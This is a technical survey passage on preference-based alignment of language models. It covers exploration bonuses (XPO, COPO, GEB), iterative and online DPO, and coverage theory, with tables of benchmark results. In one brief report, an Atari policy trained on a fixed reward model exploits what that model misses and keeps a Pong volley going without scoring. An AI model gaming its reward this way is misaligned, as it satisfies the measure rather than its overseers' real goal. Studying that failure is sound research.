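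The XPO runs departed from the algorithm in two ways. Both responses in each pair came from the current policy, although Xie and colleagues warn that this can prevent exploration when β is small, even with good coverage. The value of α also fell each round, reaching zero in the third. Any advantage in the final scores must therefore come from the first two rounds.

### Counting responses

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, return to a bonus that depends explicitly on the amount of data. Their method, COPO, adds the confidence width of Zhu and colleagues to the objective, whereas the pessimistic method subtracts it. They prove that when rewards are linear in known features, regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. If every response is its own feature, the width simplifies to a bonus of 1/√(N + λ) for a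 response that appears N times in the data, where λ is a small constant. This is essentially the error width of the two-option example.

The conversion is loose in two ways. The theorem applies the confidence width to the policy's average features, while COPO averages the widths of individual responses, which gives a larger number unless the policy always gives the same response. The theorem's matrix is also built from feature differences between the two responses in each compared pair, so counts of single responses don't reproduce it.

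Since the same long response hardly ever appears twice, COPO estimates N with a small network on top of the language model. Each time a response enters the data, it receives a fresh list of random coin flips, +1 or −1, and the network learns to predict them. The network can match the flips exactly for a response seen once, but for one seen a hundred times, the best prediction is the average of a hundred flips, which is close to zero. The square of the best prediction is 1/N on average, so the size of the output gives an estimate of the count. Similar responses produce similar outputs and share their counts, so the bonus depends on which responses the network treats as similar.

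Bai and colleagues report that COPO outperformed strong online baselines with both Zephyr and Llama 3 models. Of the online training bonuses described here, COPO's is closest to the quantity in the theory, because it shrinks as evidence about a response accumulates.

### Can the bonus be empty?

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind these bonuses fails to produce optimism. Their argument uses the free constant in the reward:

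1. The bonus is the highest penalized reward that any policy can earn under r, which equals β log Z(x) = β log E_ref[ exp(r/β) ].
2. Replace r by the reward that the policy implies, β log(π/π_ref). DPO can drop the constant because it never affects a comparison.
3. The bonus becomes β log E_ref[ π/π_ref ]. The expectation is the sum of π over all responses, which is 1, so the bonus is zero for every policy.

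Training with the bonus therefore yields the same policies as training without it. If the constant stays free, the bonus can grow without limit, but it grows by the same amount for every policy, so it still can't favour one over another. Li and colleagues confirmed this with a baseline that implements the formula literally and has the same loss and scores as DPO.

They then replace the KL penalty with other divergences. Under the Hellinger distance, for example, step 3 gives a bonus proportional to the average of √(π/π_ref) over the reference policy's responses. The bonus is largest when π equals π_ref, so it discourages exploration. Their lemma shows that the same problem occurs for a family of divergences that includes forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the KL formula.

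A further theorem extends the claim to more divergences, including χ², but its proof shows only that the bonus has a stationary point at the reference policy. The claim is false for χ², where the bonus equals β times the χ² divergence. The stationary point is therefore a minimum, and the bonus rewards moving away from the reference policy.

The KL lemma is correct, but none of the three published methods uses the formula it covers. Li and colleagues attribute that formula to SELM and VPO, yet both fix the constant before deriving their losses. SELM's informal starting point has the problem, but subtracting the reference response's reward removes it. VPO fixes the average reward under π_cal at zero, so step 2 can no longer drop the constant, and the bonus depends on the policy. The lemma doesn't apply to XPO because its extra term contains the log-probabilities of particular sampled responses,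 whose true rewards don't change with the fitted policy. This is also true in the XPO experiments, where the responses came from the current policy, although the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover those runs.

The results for other divergences also cover no published method, since SELM, VPO and XPO all use KL. The anchor in SELM's correction, the reference policy's average reward, isn't specific to KL, although Li and colleagues say the correction can't extend beyond it. The correction's simple logarithmic term is specific to KL. If the bonus is the best penalized reward minus the reference policy's average reward, choosing the reference policy gives zero, so the bonus is never negative. It is zero only when the reference policy is the best policy. This holds for any penalty that is zero at the reference policy and positive elsewhere, provided the best policy is unique.

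Li and colleagues' objection to VPO's implementation is partly right. VPO's theorem requires a calibration policy chosen in advance, but Cen and colleagues use rejected responses, which come from a policy that keeps changing. Li and colleagues object that these responses don't have an average reward of zero, but any fixed set of responses can meet that condition if the reward is shifted, which changes no comparison. They also acknowledge in an appendix that the implemented losses of all three methods differ from the refuted formula and remain effective.

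### GEB and its tests

Their alternative, the general exploratory bonus (GEB), adds a term to the reward that counteracts the penalty's pull toward the reference policy. They call a bonus optimistic if it pushes a response's probability up more strongly, or down less strongly, when the reference policy rarely gives that response. With a KL penalty, one version of GEB subtracts the average of π(y|x) over the reference policy's responses. The losses of SELM, XPO and VPO are special cases of the framework.

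This condition is easier to check than a confidence bound, but it equates rarity with uncertainty. A fluent answer and a string of random characters may be equally rare, and the condition does not limit how many comparisons the learner needs to tell them apart. In the version above, if a response has 200 tokens with probability 0.5 each, π(y|x) is about 10^−60, so the bonus has practically no effect on training unless the implementation rescales it.

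Li and colleagues compared all the methods over three rounds of training with a KL penalty. The table gives win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts.

| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

GEB beat plain DPO on both models by one to three points, while none of the three older methods beat it on both. Over five runs, GEB's advantage under KL was statistically significant for all three versions on Mistral and for two of three on Llama. But part of the gain comes from applying the bonus only to rejected responses, which doesn't follow from the derivation. Li and colleagues do this so that the bonus doesn't lower the probability of preferred responses. With the bonus on all responses, the best Mistral result fell from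 81.0% to 79.8%.

Some evidence suggests that GEB works for the stated reason, since the models trained with it sampled more responses that the reference policy rarely gives. However, the variety of their wording hardly changed. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 27.0% for DPO and between 26.9% and 27.4% for GEB.

The clearest gains came on problems chosen to require exploration. Li and colleagues took about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved within two attempts, leaving 12,000. A program checked the answers, and each training pair still needed one correct and one wrong response. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a high-school competition, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct was 23% with DPO and 28–29% with GEB. On a set of olympiad problems, it was 58% with DPO and 65–66% with GEB.

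### The limit set by the base model

If the base model solved each of those 12,000 problems once in a million attempts, 64 attempts at each would produce fewer than one correct response in total, on average. A bonus doesn't easily fix this, because lowering the probability of familiar responses tends to move that probability to other responses that are already fairly likely. A response with a probability of one in a billion stays extremely rare.

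Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, make this precise by separating the amount of feedback a learner needs from the amount of computation. They consider policies that reweight the base model by the exponential of a linear reward, and learners that can use the base model only by sampling from it. A learner can succeed with little feedback even when coverage is poor, but any algorithm in this framework will then need a lot of computation, because it has to find the valuable responses before anyone can judge them. This doesn't contradict XPO's theorem, which counts only comparisons and assumes that the minimization in step 3 can be done.

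Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many responses from the base model and uses them to narrow the search to a small, informative set. It needs close to the minimum feedback and runs efficiently when coverage is good. They also prove that methods which intervene only during training, and return a policy of the assumed form, can't offer a similar guarantee in polynomial time. For a developer, this is a reason to use computation for sampling and selecting responses rather than rely on a modified loss alone.

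Coverage in turn depends on pretraining. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies why next-token prediction produces models that later training can improve. Models with the same average log-loss, the usual measure of pretraining, can differ in coverage. Suppose one model makes every good response 2.7 times rarer than it is in the data, while another reproduces 90% of good responses at the right rate and makes the remaining 10% about 22,000 times rarer. Both lose one nat on average, but a hundred samples from the second model will usually miss the responses in that 10%. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how often a good response is more than N times rarer under the model than in the data. They prove that next-token prediction improves this measure faster than it improves the log-loss, and that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed.

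Bonuses based on a model's hidden states, its internal representation of a text, improve the search, but the base model's coverage still limits it. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls and colleagues (2025) reward responses whose hidden states differ from those already seen. On AIME 2024 problems, their 7-billion-parameter model did as well with 80 attempts as a model trained with ordinary GRPO did with 256. Needing about a third as many attempts helps when a correct derivation appears once in a few hundred samples, but it makes little difference when one appears once in a billion.

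The limit is less strict when the learner can explore in stages. Under stronger assumptions about the model's representation, Foster and colleagues prove that the running time can depend on coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. A 200-token derivation may have a probability of 10^−60 even though each token is a likely continuation of the text before it. A learner that can recognize progress partway through doesn't have to wait for the whole derivation to appear by chance. All the DPO bonuses here rely on comparisons between finished responses, which don't directly show progress within a response.

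## Iterated preference collection and online DPO

XPO, SELM and VPO add their bonuses to a training loop older than DPO. In this loop, the model produces new responses, a judge compares them, and training continues on the enlarged dataset. The theory behind the loop depends heavily on who the judge is.

### Labels on current behaviour

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. The policy learned from a reward model's estimates while people compared clips of the policy's behaviour and the reward model learned from all the comparisons so far. With 700 human labels per task, the robots did nearly as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

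The researchers then removed one component at a time. When they gathered all the labels at the start of training, the failure that theory predicts appeared. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited what the model missed. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same volley going indefinitely.

They also selected which clips to show. Three reward models, each trained on a different random resample of the comparisons, predicted the winner of about ten times as many pairs as people would see. People then compared the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Coste and colleagues later subtracted this kind of disagreement from the reward to keep a policy away from uncertain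 responses, rather than using it to select them for labelling.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran a slower version of the loop at Anthropic with a 52-billion-parameter language model. Roughly once a week for five weeks, they trained new reward models and policies, had crowdworkers converse with the policies, and added the new comparisons to the old. This produced 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, on top of 96,000 earlier ones. They collected data this way because a policy trained for high scores produces responses at the top of the score range, where the reward model was trained on few comparisons. If the reward model overrates those responses, the new labels correct it, just as trying an overrated option corrects the estimate of its value. But a response that the reward model underrates may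 never come up, and training also tends to make a policy's output less varied, so the team deployed several snapshots of the policy at once.

To test the approach, they trained two policies with the same settings and the same number of comparisons. One used 44,000 comparisons of responses from the original model. The other used about 15,000 of those, plus 15,000 collected with best-of-N sampling (usually N = 16) and 15,000 collected with the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The result is good evidence for collecting comparisons from better policies, but it doesn't separate the effect of weekly retraining from that of best-of-N sampling.

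DPO then made training without the loop much less demanding. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Workflow* that PPO keeps up to four large models in memory (the policy, a value network, the reward model and the reference policy) and needs laborious tuning. Zephyr, an open project from 2023, published a complete DPO recipe that many others copied. These projects mostly trained on fixed datasets of responses written by other models.

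### Fresh labels and fixed judges

When researchers restored the loop of generating and comparing new responses for DPO, they usually had a reward model or language model with fixed parameters make the comparisons, rather than people. *D2PO* (2024) describes such methods as online with respect to the policy but not with respect to preferences. Researchers also disagree about whether PPO with a fixed reward model is online. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, count it as online because the policy gets feedback on its own responses, while Xiong and colleagues count it as offline because it collects no new human preferences.

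The two procedures differ in what they can learn. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on 50,000 human comparisons and then uses it to label a million new pairs. The new labels all come from the reward model, so they add no information about human preferences beyond what it already contains. If it overrates lists, it will overrate them in every round. The labels can still improve the policy. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a reward model generalizes better than a policy trained on the same comparisons, since judging a response is simpler than writing one. If so, training on the new labels would pass that advantage on to the policy. A separate language model used as a judge may also add information that the comparisons lack, but its errors too stay the same from round to round.

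The theorems of Xiong and colleagues and Xie and colleagues, like the online guarantee for greedy sampling, require new labels that follow the true Bradley–Terry preferences. If a fixed judge supplies the labels, the theorems apply only when the judge's preferences are treated as the true ones. They then guarantee a policy close to the best by the judge's standards, even if the judge overrates lists. The judge must also choose at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Under those probabilities, a response with a reward 0.1 higher than another's would lose 47.5% of their comparisons, but a reward model that simply ranks responses picks it every time. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the implied reward gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

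Between these two cases, a developer can occasionally update the judge using a better but scarce source of feedback. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research, with Haiku also serving as the reward model. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 stands in for the expert and gives the reward model written feedback.

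### The online DPO loop

The algorithm of Guo and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt.
2. Sample two responses from the current policy.
3. Ask a large language model which is better. It sees the pair in both orders, and the average of the two scores decides, which offsets any preference for the response in a particular position.
4. Take one gradient step on the DPO loss for this pair, with the original model as the reference policy.

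The gradient in step 4 treats the two responses as fixed data, although the policy being updated has just produced them. The method therefore needs none of the techniques PPO uses to estimate how changing the policy alters its samples.

Iterative DPO, as described by Xiong and colleagues and Dong and colleagues, works in a few large rounds. In each round, the current policy answers thousands of prompts, a judge labels the responses, and DPO trains on all the pairs collected so far. This is easier to run, but within each round the data come from an increasingly outdated policy. Both groups keep the original model as the reference policy throughout, while some other projects replace it each round with the latest policy, which weakens the KL penalty. If every round reached its exact optimum for the same reward r, the policy after T rounds with an updated reference would be proportional to π_ref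 · exp(T·r/β), where π_ref is the original model, as if the developer had divided β by T. At β = 1, a response with reference probability 10% and a reward 1 higher than the alternative reaches 23% with a fixed reference, as before, but would reach 69% after three rounds with an updated one.

### What the experiments found

Guo and colleagues trained the smallest PaLM 2 model and used the large PaLM 2 as the judge. On summaries of Reddit posts, offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 training steps, while online DPO's kept rising. They then asked people to compare outputs from the best version of each.

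| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

Two other preference losses, IPO and SLiC, gained at least as much on the summaries. But the offline runs used human labels on responses from other models, while the online runs used PaLM 2's labels on the policy's own responses. The comparison changes both the judge and the source of the responses, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The judge certainly has a strong influence. When the researchers instructed it to prefer short responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and quality was still higher than the supervised model's. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Direct Advantage Regression* that asking an AI judge only to choose between two responses wastes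 much of the information it can provide. They found that the judge's numerical scores agreed with people more often than its choices did.

Xiong and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of new labels from that of new samples. They used a 3-billion-parameter policy and a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model, and gave every method 77,000 gold labels. Iterative DPO used 25,000 of these on existing pairs and 52,000 on new pairs over three rounds. Rejection sampling optimization (RSO) used all of its labels at the start to train a reward model, then used that model to select and label new samples for DPO.

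RSO tries to sample from the optimal policy by rejecting most of the reference policy's responses. With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1 between the average response and the best one, it would keep about one sample in 22,000. A multi-step version moves towards the optimal policy through a series of intermediate policies. In the same example, eleven steps would each keep about 40% of the samples.

| Method | Gold labels on new samples | Gold reward | GPT-4 score against offline DPO |
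|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | no | 2.15 | 0.50 |
| RSO | no | 2.25 | 0.53 |
| Multi-step RSO | no | 2.59 | 0.57 |
| Iterative DPO | yes | 2.67 | 0.65 |

Multi-step RSO achieved about 85% of iterative DPO's gain over offline DPO, measured by gold reward, without any new gold labels. The difference between the two was wider in GPT-4's judgments, but these covered only 100 prompts, and on prompts from another dataset the two methods scored 0.60 and 0.59. Length doesn't explain the gains, since multi-step RSO's responses were as long as offline DPO's. Most of the improvement in this experiment seems to have come from sampling new responses, which a fixed reward model can support. Xiong and colleagues still rank this approach second to collecting new human labels because of the risk of overoptimization.

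Dong and colleagues published an open recipe for applying the method to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They trained a reward model on public preference data and then ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. The table shows scores on two chat benchmarks and the effect of changing the judge.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 10.2 | 5.6 |
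| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Iterative DPO, rewards penalized for length | 38.1 | 22.1 |
| Iterative DPO, with UltraRM-13B as judge | 20.7 | 24.3 |

Iterating raised the AlpacaEval score by 8.8 points. Switching to UltraRM-13B, a reward model with a stronger bias towards long responses, lowered it by 10.6 points, to below the score for offline DPO. The length penalty shortened responses by about 40%, raising the score on one of the two benchmarks and lowering it on the other. These results would be expected of a loop with a fixed reward model, because more sampling brings the policy closer to the responses that the reward model scores highly.

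The main argument against iterated preference collection is its cost. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also finds that iterative DPO consistently beats offline DPO, but calls it expensive because each round requires new responses and labels. OPTUNE, a method described in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), reduces this cost by regenerating only the low-scoring responses.

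### From a second sampler to the best and worst of n

The online algorithm in the theory of Xiong and colleagues draws the two responses in each pair from different policies. The main policy is greedy, maximizing the KL-penalized reward under the current reward model. A second policy, which they call the enhancer, exists only to produce informative comparisons. It maximizes Zhu and colleagues' confidence width, measured between the two policies:

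Γ = b · √( (φ₂ − φ₁)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ₂ − φ₁) ),

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the average features of the two policies' responses, Σ again adds up past feature differences, and b sets the confidence level. A constraint keeps β times its KL divergence from the main policy below Γ, so it may move far away only if it gains enough information by doing so. The proof has four steps:

1. The main policy's shortfall is at most the uncertainty about the difference between it and the optimal policy.
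2. With high probability, the optimal policy satisfies the enhancer's constraint. The enhancer picks the most uncertain policy that does, so its Γ is at least as large as the uncertainty in step 1.
3. Comparing the two policies' responses adds their difference to Σ and reduces the uncertainty in that direction. With d features there are only d independent directions, so Γ can stay large for only about d rounds, up to logarithmic factors.
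4. In some round Γ is therefore small, and the main policy of that round is close to optimal.

If the existing data cover the optimal policy well, the theory allows the reference policy to replace the enhancer. The gold-model experiment used this simpler option, so it didn't test the search for uncertainty.

For a neural network, Γ has no formula, so the implementations replace the enhancer with variants of the main policy. Xiong and colleagues mention checkpoints from different stages of training, which Anthropic used, as well as different sampling temperatures and best-of-n. In a larger run with a 7-billion-parameter model, they used best-of-8. Dong and colleagues replaced both policies. They sampled 16 responses per prompt (their description of the method gives 8), half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7, and paired the response that the reward model scored highest with the one it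 scored lowest. They state that this choice has the same theoretical guarantee.

That is hard to accept, because a large difference in estimated reward isn't the same as a large uncertainty. Suppose responses differ in length and accuracy, with estimated weights of 1 and 0.1, and past comparisons have tested length 100 times and accuracy once, so that Σ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A pair that differs by one unit of length has an estimated reward gap of 1 and a Γ of 0.1b, while a pair that differs by one unit of accuracy has a gap of 0.1 and a Γ of b. The enhancer would select the accuracy pair, but picking the best and worst responses favours the length pair, whose outcome the reward model can already predict with confidence.

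A more basic problem is that the recipe uses the same model to rank the responses and to label each pair, so the outcome of every comparison is known in advance. Step 3 of the proof then fails for any choice of pairs, because no comparison reduces the uncertainty about what people want. The substitute does meet the other requirement of the enhancer's design, which is to stay near the main policy. The best of n responses has a KL divergence from the main policy of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 nats for n = 8 and 1.8 for n = 16.

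Pairing the best and worst responses is still useful in practice because it gives DPO a clear contrast to learn from, and a reward model is less likely to misrank two responses when the gap between them is wide. But this helps the policy learn the judge's existing preferences, whereas the enhancer was meant to find where those preferences are wrong. Dong and colleagues call rejection sampling a heuristic and leave better exploration to future work. A developer who can pay for human labels can approximate the enhancer more closely with the selection rule of Christiano and colleagues, which picks the pairs whose predicted reward gap varies most across reward models trained on resampled data. When rewards are linear, the variance of this gap approximates the square of Γ, up to a constant, so the rule picks roughly the most informative pairs among the n samples.

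## Why on-policy data helps

Online DPO usually gets its labels from a fixed reward model, yet it tends to beat training directly on the original human comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explain why this is odd when the reward model was trained on those same comparisons. By the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, fitting a reward model to a dataset can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any. Sampling from the policy doesn't add any either, because the samples contain no new human judgments.

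They also prove that, under idealized assumptions, training a separate reward model makes no difference. Suppose the reward model can express exactly the reward functions that policies imply through their log-probabilities, as in DPO, that training finds the exact optimum at each stage, and that the policy class contains this optimum. Then fitting a reward model and optimizing a policy against it gives the same policy as DPO, regardless of how many comparisons there are or what they cover.

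Their experiments contradict this. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts with offline and online DPO, using the same starting checkpoint, comparisons and hyperparameters for both. In the online version, a reward model trained on the comparisons ranked 25 summaries per prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. Online DPO's win rate, judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when both methods had only a fraction of the data. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same comparisons more than a second offline pass did. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must therefore fail in a way that affects performance, and researchers disagree about which one.

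### Coverage near the reference policy

Song and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage. They prove that DPO needs global coverage, which means a cap on π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) that holds for every policy and every response. This cap came to 10^47 for ten-token texts. Online training with a KL penalty needs the cap to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

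The proof for DPO uses three responses, of which the reference policy produces only the first two. Suppose it produces each of these half the time, both have a true reward of zero, and β = 0.1. A policy that produces each of them 45% of the time implies a reward of about −0.01 for both, which is very close to the true reward for every response that can appear in the data. The other 10% of its probability goes to the third response. Since the reference policy never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite, and the policy's value under the penalized objective is minus infinity. The DPO loss doesn't reflect this, because it is computed only on responses in the dataset.

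Online training measures the KL divergence on the policy's own samples. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy can be at most 2R/β nats from the reference policy, because the penalty for moving further would exceed any possible gain in score. Local coverage then limits how much larger the reward model's error can be on the trained policy's responses than on the reference policy's. The shortfall in the penalized objective is at most a constant times the local coverage coefficient times the typical reward error.

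This partly explains why on-policy data helps. The new samples contain no information about preferences, but they show where the policy has put its probability, which a loss computed on a fixed dataset can't show. The bound on the scores also matters. DPO's implied reward has no natural upper limit, so in practice the two methods use different sets of reward functions, while the equivalence theorem assumes they use the same one.

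The local condition is weaker than the global one but may still be very demanding. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, a policy can diverge from the reference policy by up to 20 nats. Such a policy can give a response half the time even if that response is more than 10^17 times rarer under the reference policy. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient can grow exponentially, but they assume that it is reasonably small.

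Their hybrid algorithm, HyPO, adds the KL measurement that DPO lacks. Each step computes the DPO loss on a batch of existing comparisons, then samples unlabeled responses from the current policy to estimate and penalize the KL divergence. These unlabeled samples appear to help. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence of 49 nats, compared with 44.4% and 69 nats for DPO. After training on chat data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted for length) with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO.

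HyPO still did worse on the summaries than PPO did in published results. Swamy and colleagues add that their own offline and online runs used the same regularizer, so a failure to stay near the reference policy can't explain the whole gap. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because DPO's regularizer acts on the responses in the training pairs, and in the online runs the policy had written those responses itself. The same regularizer may therefore have controlled the policy's behaviour better online.

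### Coverage that improves with each round

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies how coverage changes when each round of DPO uses new pairs from the latest policy. It assumes that each policy reweights the reference policy by the exponential of a linear function of known features, and that an annotator whose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model labels every new pair.

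If the first batch is large enough, the first update brings the policy closer to the target policy, the optimum of the KL-penalized objective. The updated policy then covers the target's responses better than the reference policy did, so a second batch of the same size, sampled from the updated policy, leaves a smaller error. This improves coverage again, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a limit set by the batch size.

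To compare the two kinds of training, let R bound the size of the feature weights, and let C be the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance R of it. To estimate the target's weights to within ε,

- any offline method needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case;
- on-policy DPO needs on the order of R²/ε² or C · log(R/ε), whichever is larger.

With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.01, and leaving out constants and further logarithms, the offline method needs 100 million comparisons and the on-policy one 250,000. Offline, poor coverage multiplies the cost of precision. On-policy, the learner pays for poor coverage once per round, and the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the precision required. Both methods need about C comparisons before they learn much at all, so a base model that almost never gives a good response remains an obstacle. (Kim and colleagues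 also design a sampler that removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. It draws half its pairs from the current policy and half from a fixed set chosen to be informative about every feature.)

The theorem explains why human labels are more useful on the policy's own responses, but in the puzzle the labels come from a reward model fitted to the old data. In that case, like the earlier online guarantees, the theorem shows only that training can find the policy that is best under the reward model, though with fewer of the model's labels than offline training would need. That could still matter in practice, since offline DPO never obtains those labels.

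### The same loss on four datasets

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether coverage explains the gap. An 11-billion-parameter gold model relabelled four public preference datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. A 770-million-parameter policy then learned either directly from the new labels or from a proxy preference model of the same size trained on them. Both versions used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses. They differed only in the source of the responses and their labels.

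The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the supervised model, so neither method could win merely by moving less. Win rates rose and then fell in both cases, but online training did better at most distances and had the higher peak on all four datasets. The advantage was larger for summarization and helpfulness. They had searched over learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline runs but used one fixed setting online, so poor tuning of the offline method is an unlikely explanation. They then tested five others:

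1. **Coverage.** They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. In the original order this reproduces the online run exactly. In random order it did little better than the original dataset, although the responses and labels were the same. Chatbot Arena was the exception, with results close to online training.
2. **Quality of the responses.** They generated both responses in each pair with the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and had the gold model label them. The offline policy trained on these pairs was only slightly better than the supervised model, and far worse than the policy that had written its data.
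3. **Accuracy as a classifier.** The proxy preference model predicted the gold labels better than a policy of the same size did. But among the policies, accuracy had little relation to the quality of their responses. Online policies classified the original pairs with less than 50% accuracy and still wrote better responses than offline policies with 60% to 70%.
4. **The contrastive loss.** They replaced IPO with plain supervised training on the preferred response of each pair. The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, however, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training.
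5. **Model size.** With policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, the gap narrowed slowly. On two of the three tasks in this test, the shuffled data came much closer to online results as the policy grew.

For IPO at the smaller size, neither coverage nor data quality explains the gap. None of the coverage theorems explains the shuffling result, because they assume exact minimization, and the minimum of a loss doesn't depend on the order of the data. In a real run of a few thousand gradient steps, the order can matter a great deal. The supervised model may learn little from a pair that the final policy wrote if it is very unlikely to produce either response itself. Light shuffling did no harm, so the data need only come from a policy fairly close to the current one.

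A final set of offline datasets supports this reading. Pairing a response from the supervised model with one from an early online policy worked better than pairing responses from an early and a late online policy, although both kinds of pair offered a clear contrast. The original data were also hard to improve on, probably because the supervised model had been trained on those responses. But a fourth and a fifth test suggest that coverage matters more with other losses and larger models. The policies were also small T5 models, far from the best available even in 2024.

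### Learning to judge and learning to write

Swamy and colleagues propose that the gap exists because judging a response is simpler than writing one, as Xiong and colleagues had suspected. In a maze, a learner can discover from a few routes that reaching the exit without crossing a wall is good, but to learn the route directly, it needs examples of the right turn at every junction. If the rule for judging is simple, a reward model can learn it from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, which are a small part of the full set that offline DPO searches.

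The equivalence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the best fit among all functions a network can represent. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple functions, and which functions are simple depends on what the network has to output. A reward model outputs one score for a finished response. DPO computes the reward from token probabilities, and to get these right the network must represent how good each token is given everything that could follow it. Computing the implied reward from a policy only takes logarithms, whereas computing the policy from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

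Several measurements by Swamy and colleagues fit this account. Ordinary reward models predicted held-out comparisons better than models that added up token log-probabilities, though both started from the same checkpoint and used the same data. Adding DPO's reference term made the log-probability models even less accurate. Reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at choosing the best of N summaries as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't take a large network.

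They also tested other explanations. Almost tripling the number of prompts barely changed online DPO's win rate, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples help merely by making optimization easier. To check whether reward models simply make better use of varied data, they used only comparisons between the supervised model's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o. When online DPO started from the supervised model, it roughly matched offline DPO, as expected when both train on that model's responses. A round of online DPO starting from the offline policy still improved it.

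Two further experiments were meant to remove the gap by making judging as hard as writing. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, which take almost no planning. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one point at most. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human reference summary appears in the model's summary in the same order. To judge by this standard, a reward model would need the reference summary for each post, and that information would also be enough to write the best response. Online DPO did not improve the results, while another pass of offline DPO improved them slightly.

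The hypothesis predicts both results, but neither rules out other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries, which makes coverage easier, so Song and colleagues' explanation also predicts a smaller gap. A reward model that can't see the reference summary may be a poor guide to ROUGE-L, and no online method does well with a poor reward model. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will disappear with enough data, but the gap stayed constant over the range tested, which Swamy and colleagues attribute to the dataset being too small. A more decisive experiment would make judging harder without changing the length of responses or the accuracy of the reward model.

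### Gains from other models' responses

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes success with preference pairs written by two outside models, although all these explanations suggest that such pairs should help little. To train the reasoning models, the developers took 200,000 prompts, had Qwen3-32B write the preferred response to each and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B write the rejected one, and ran ordinary offline DPO. No judge compared the responses. The table gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model.

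| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 |

More supervised training on Qwen3-32B's responses made the model worse, so the gain came from the contrast between the responses in each pair. The developers also found that reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs helped more after this stage than directly after supervised training. The result shows that a gain doesn't require on-policy data, but they didn't test on-policy pairs, which might have worked better.

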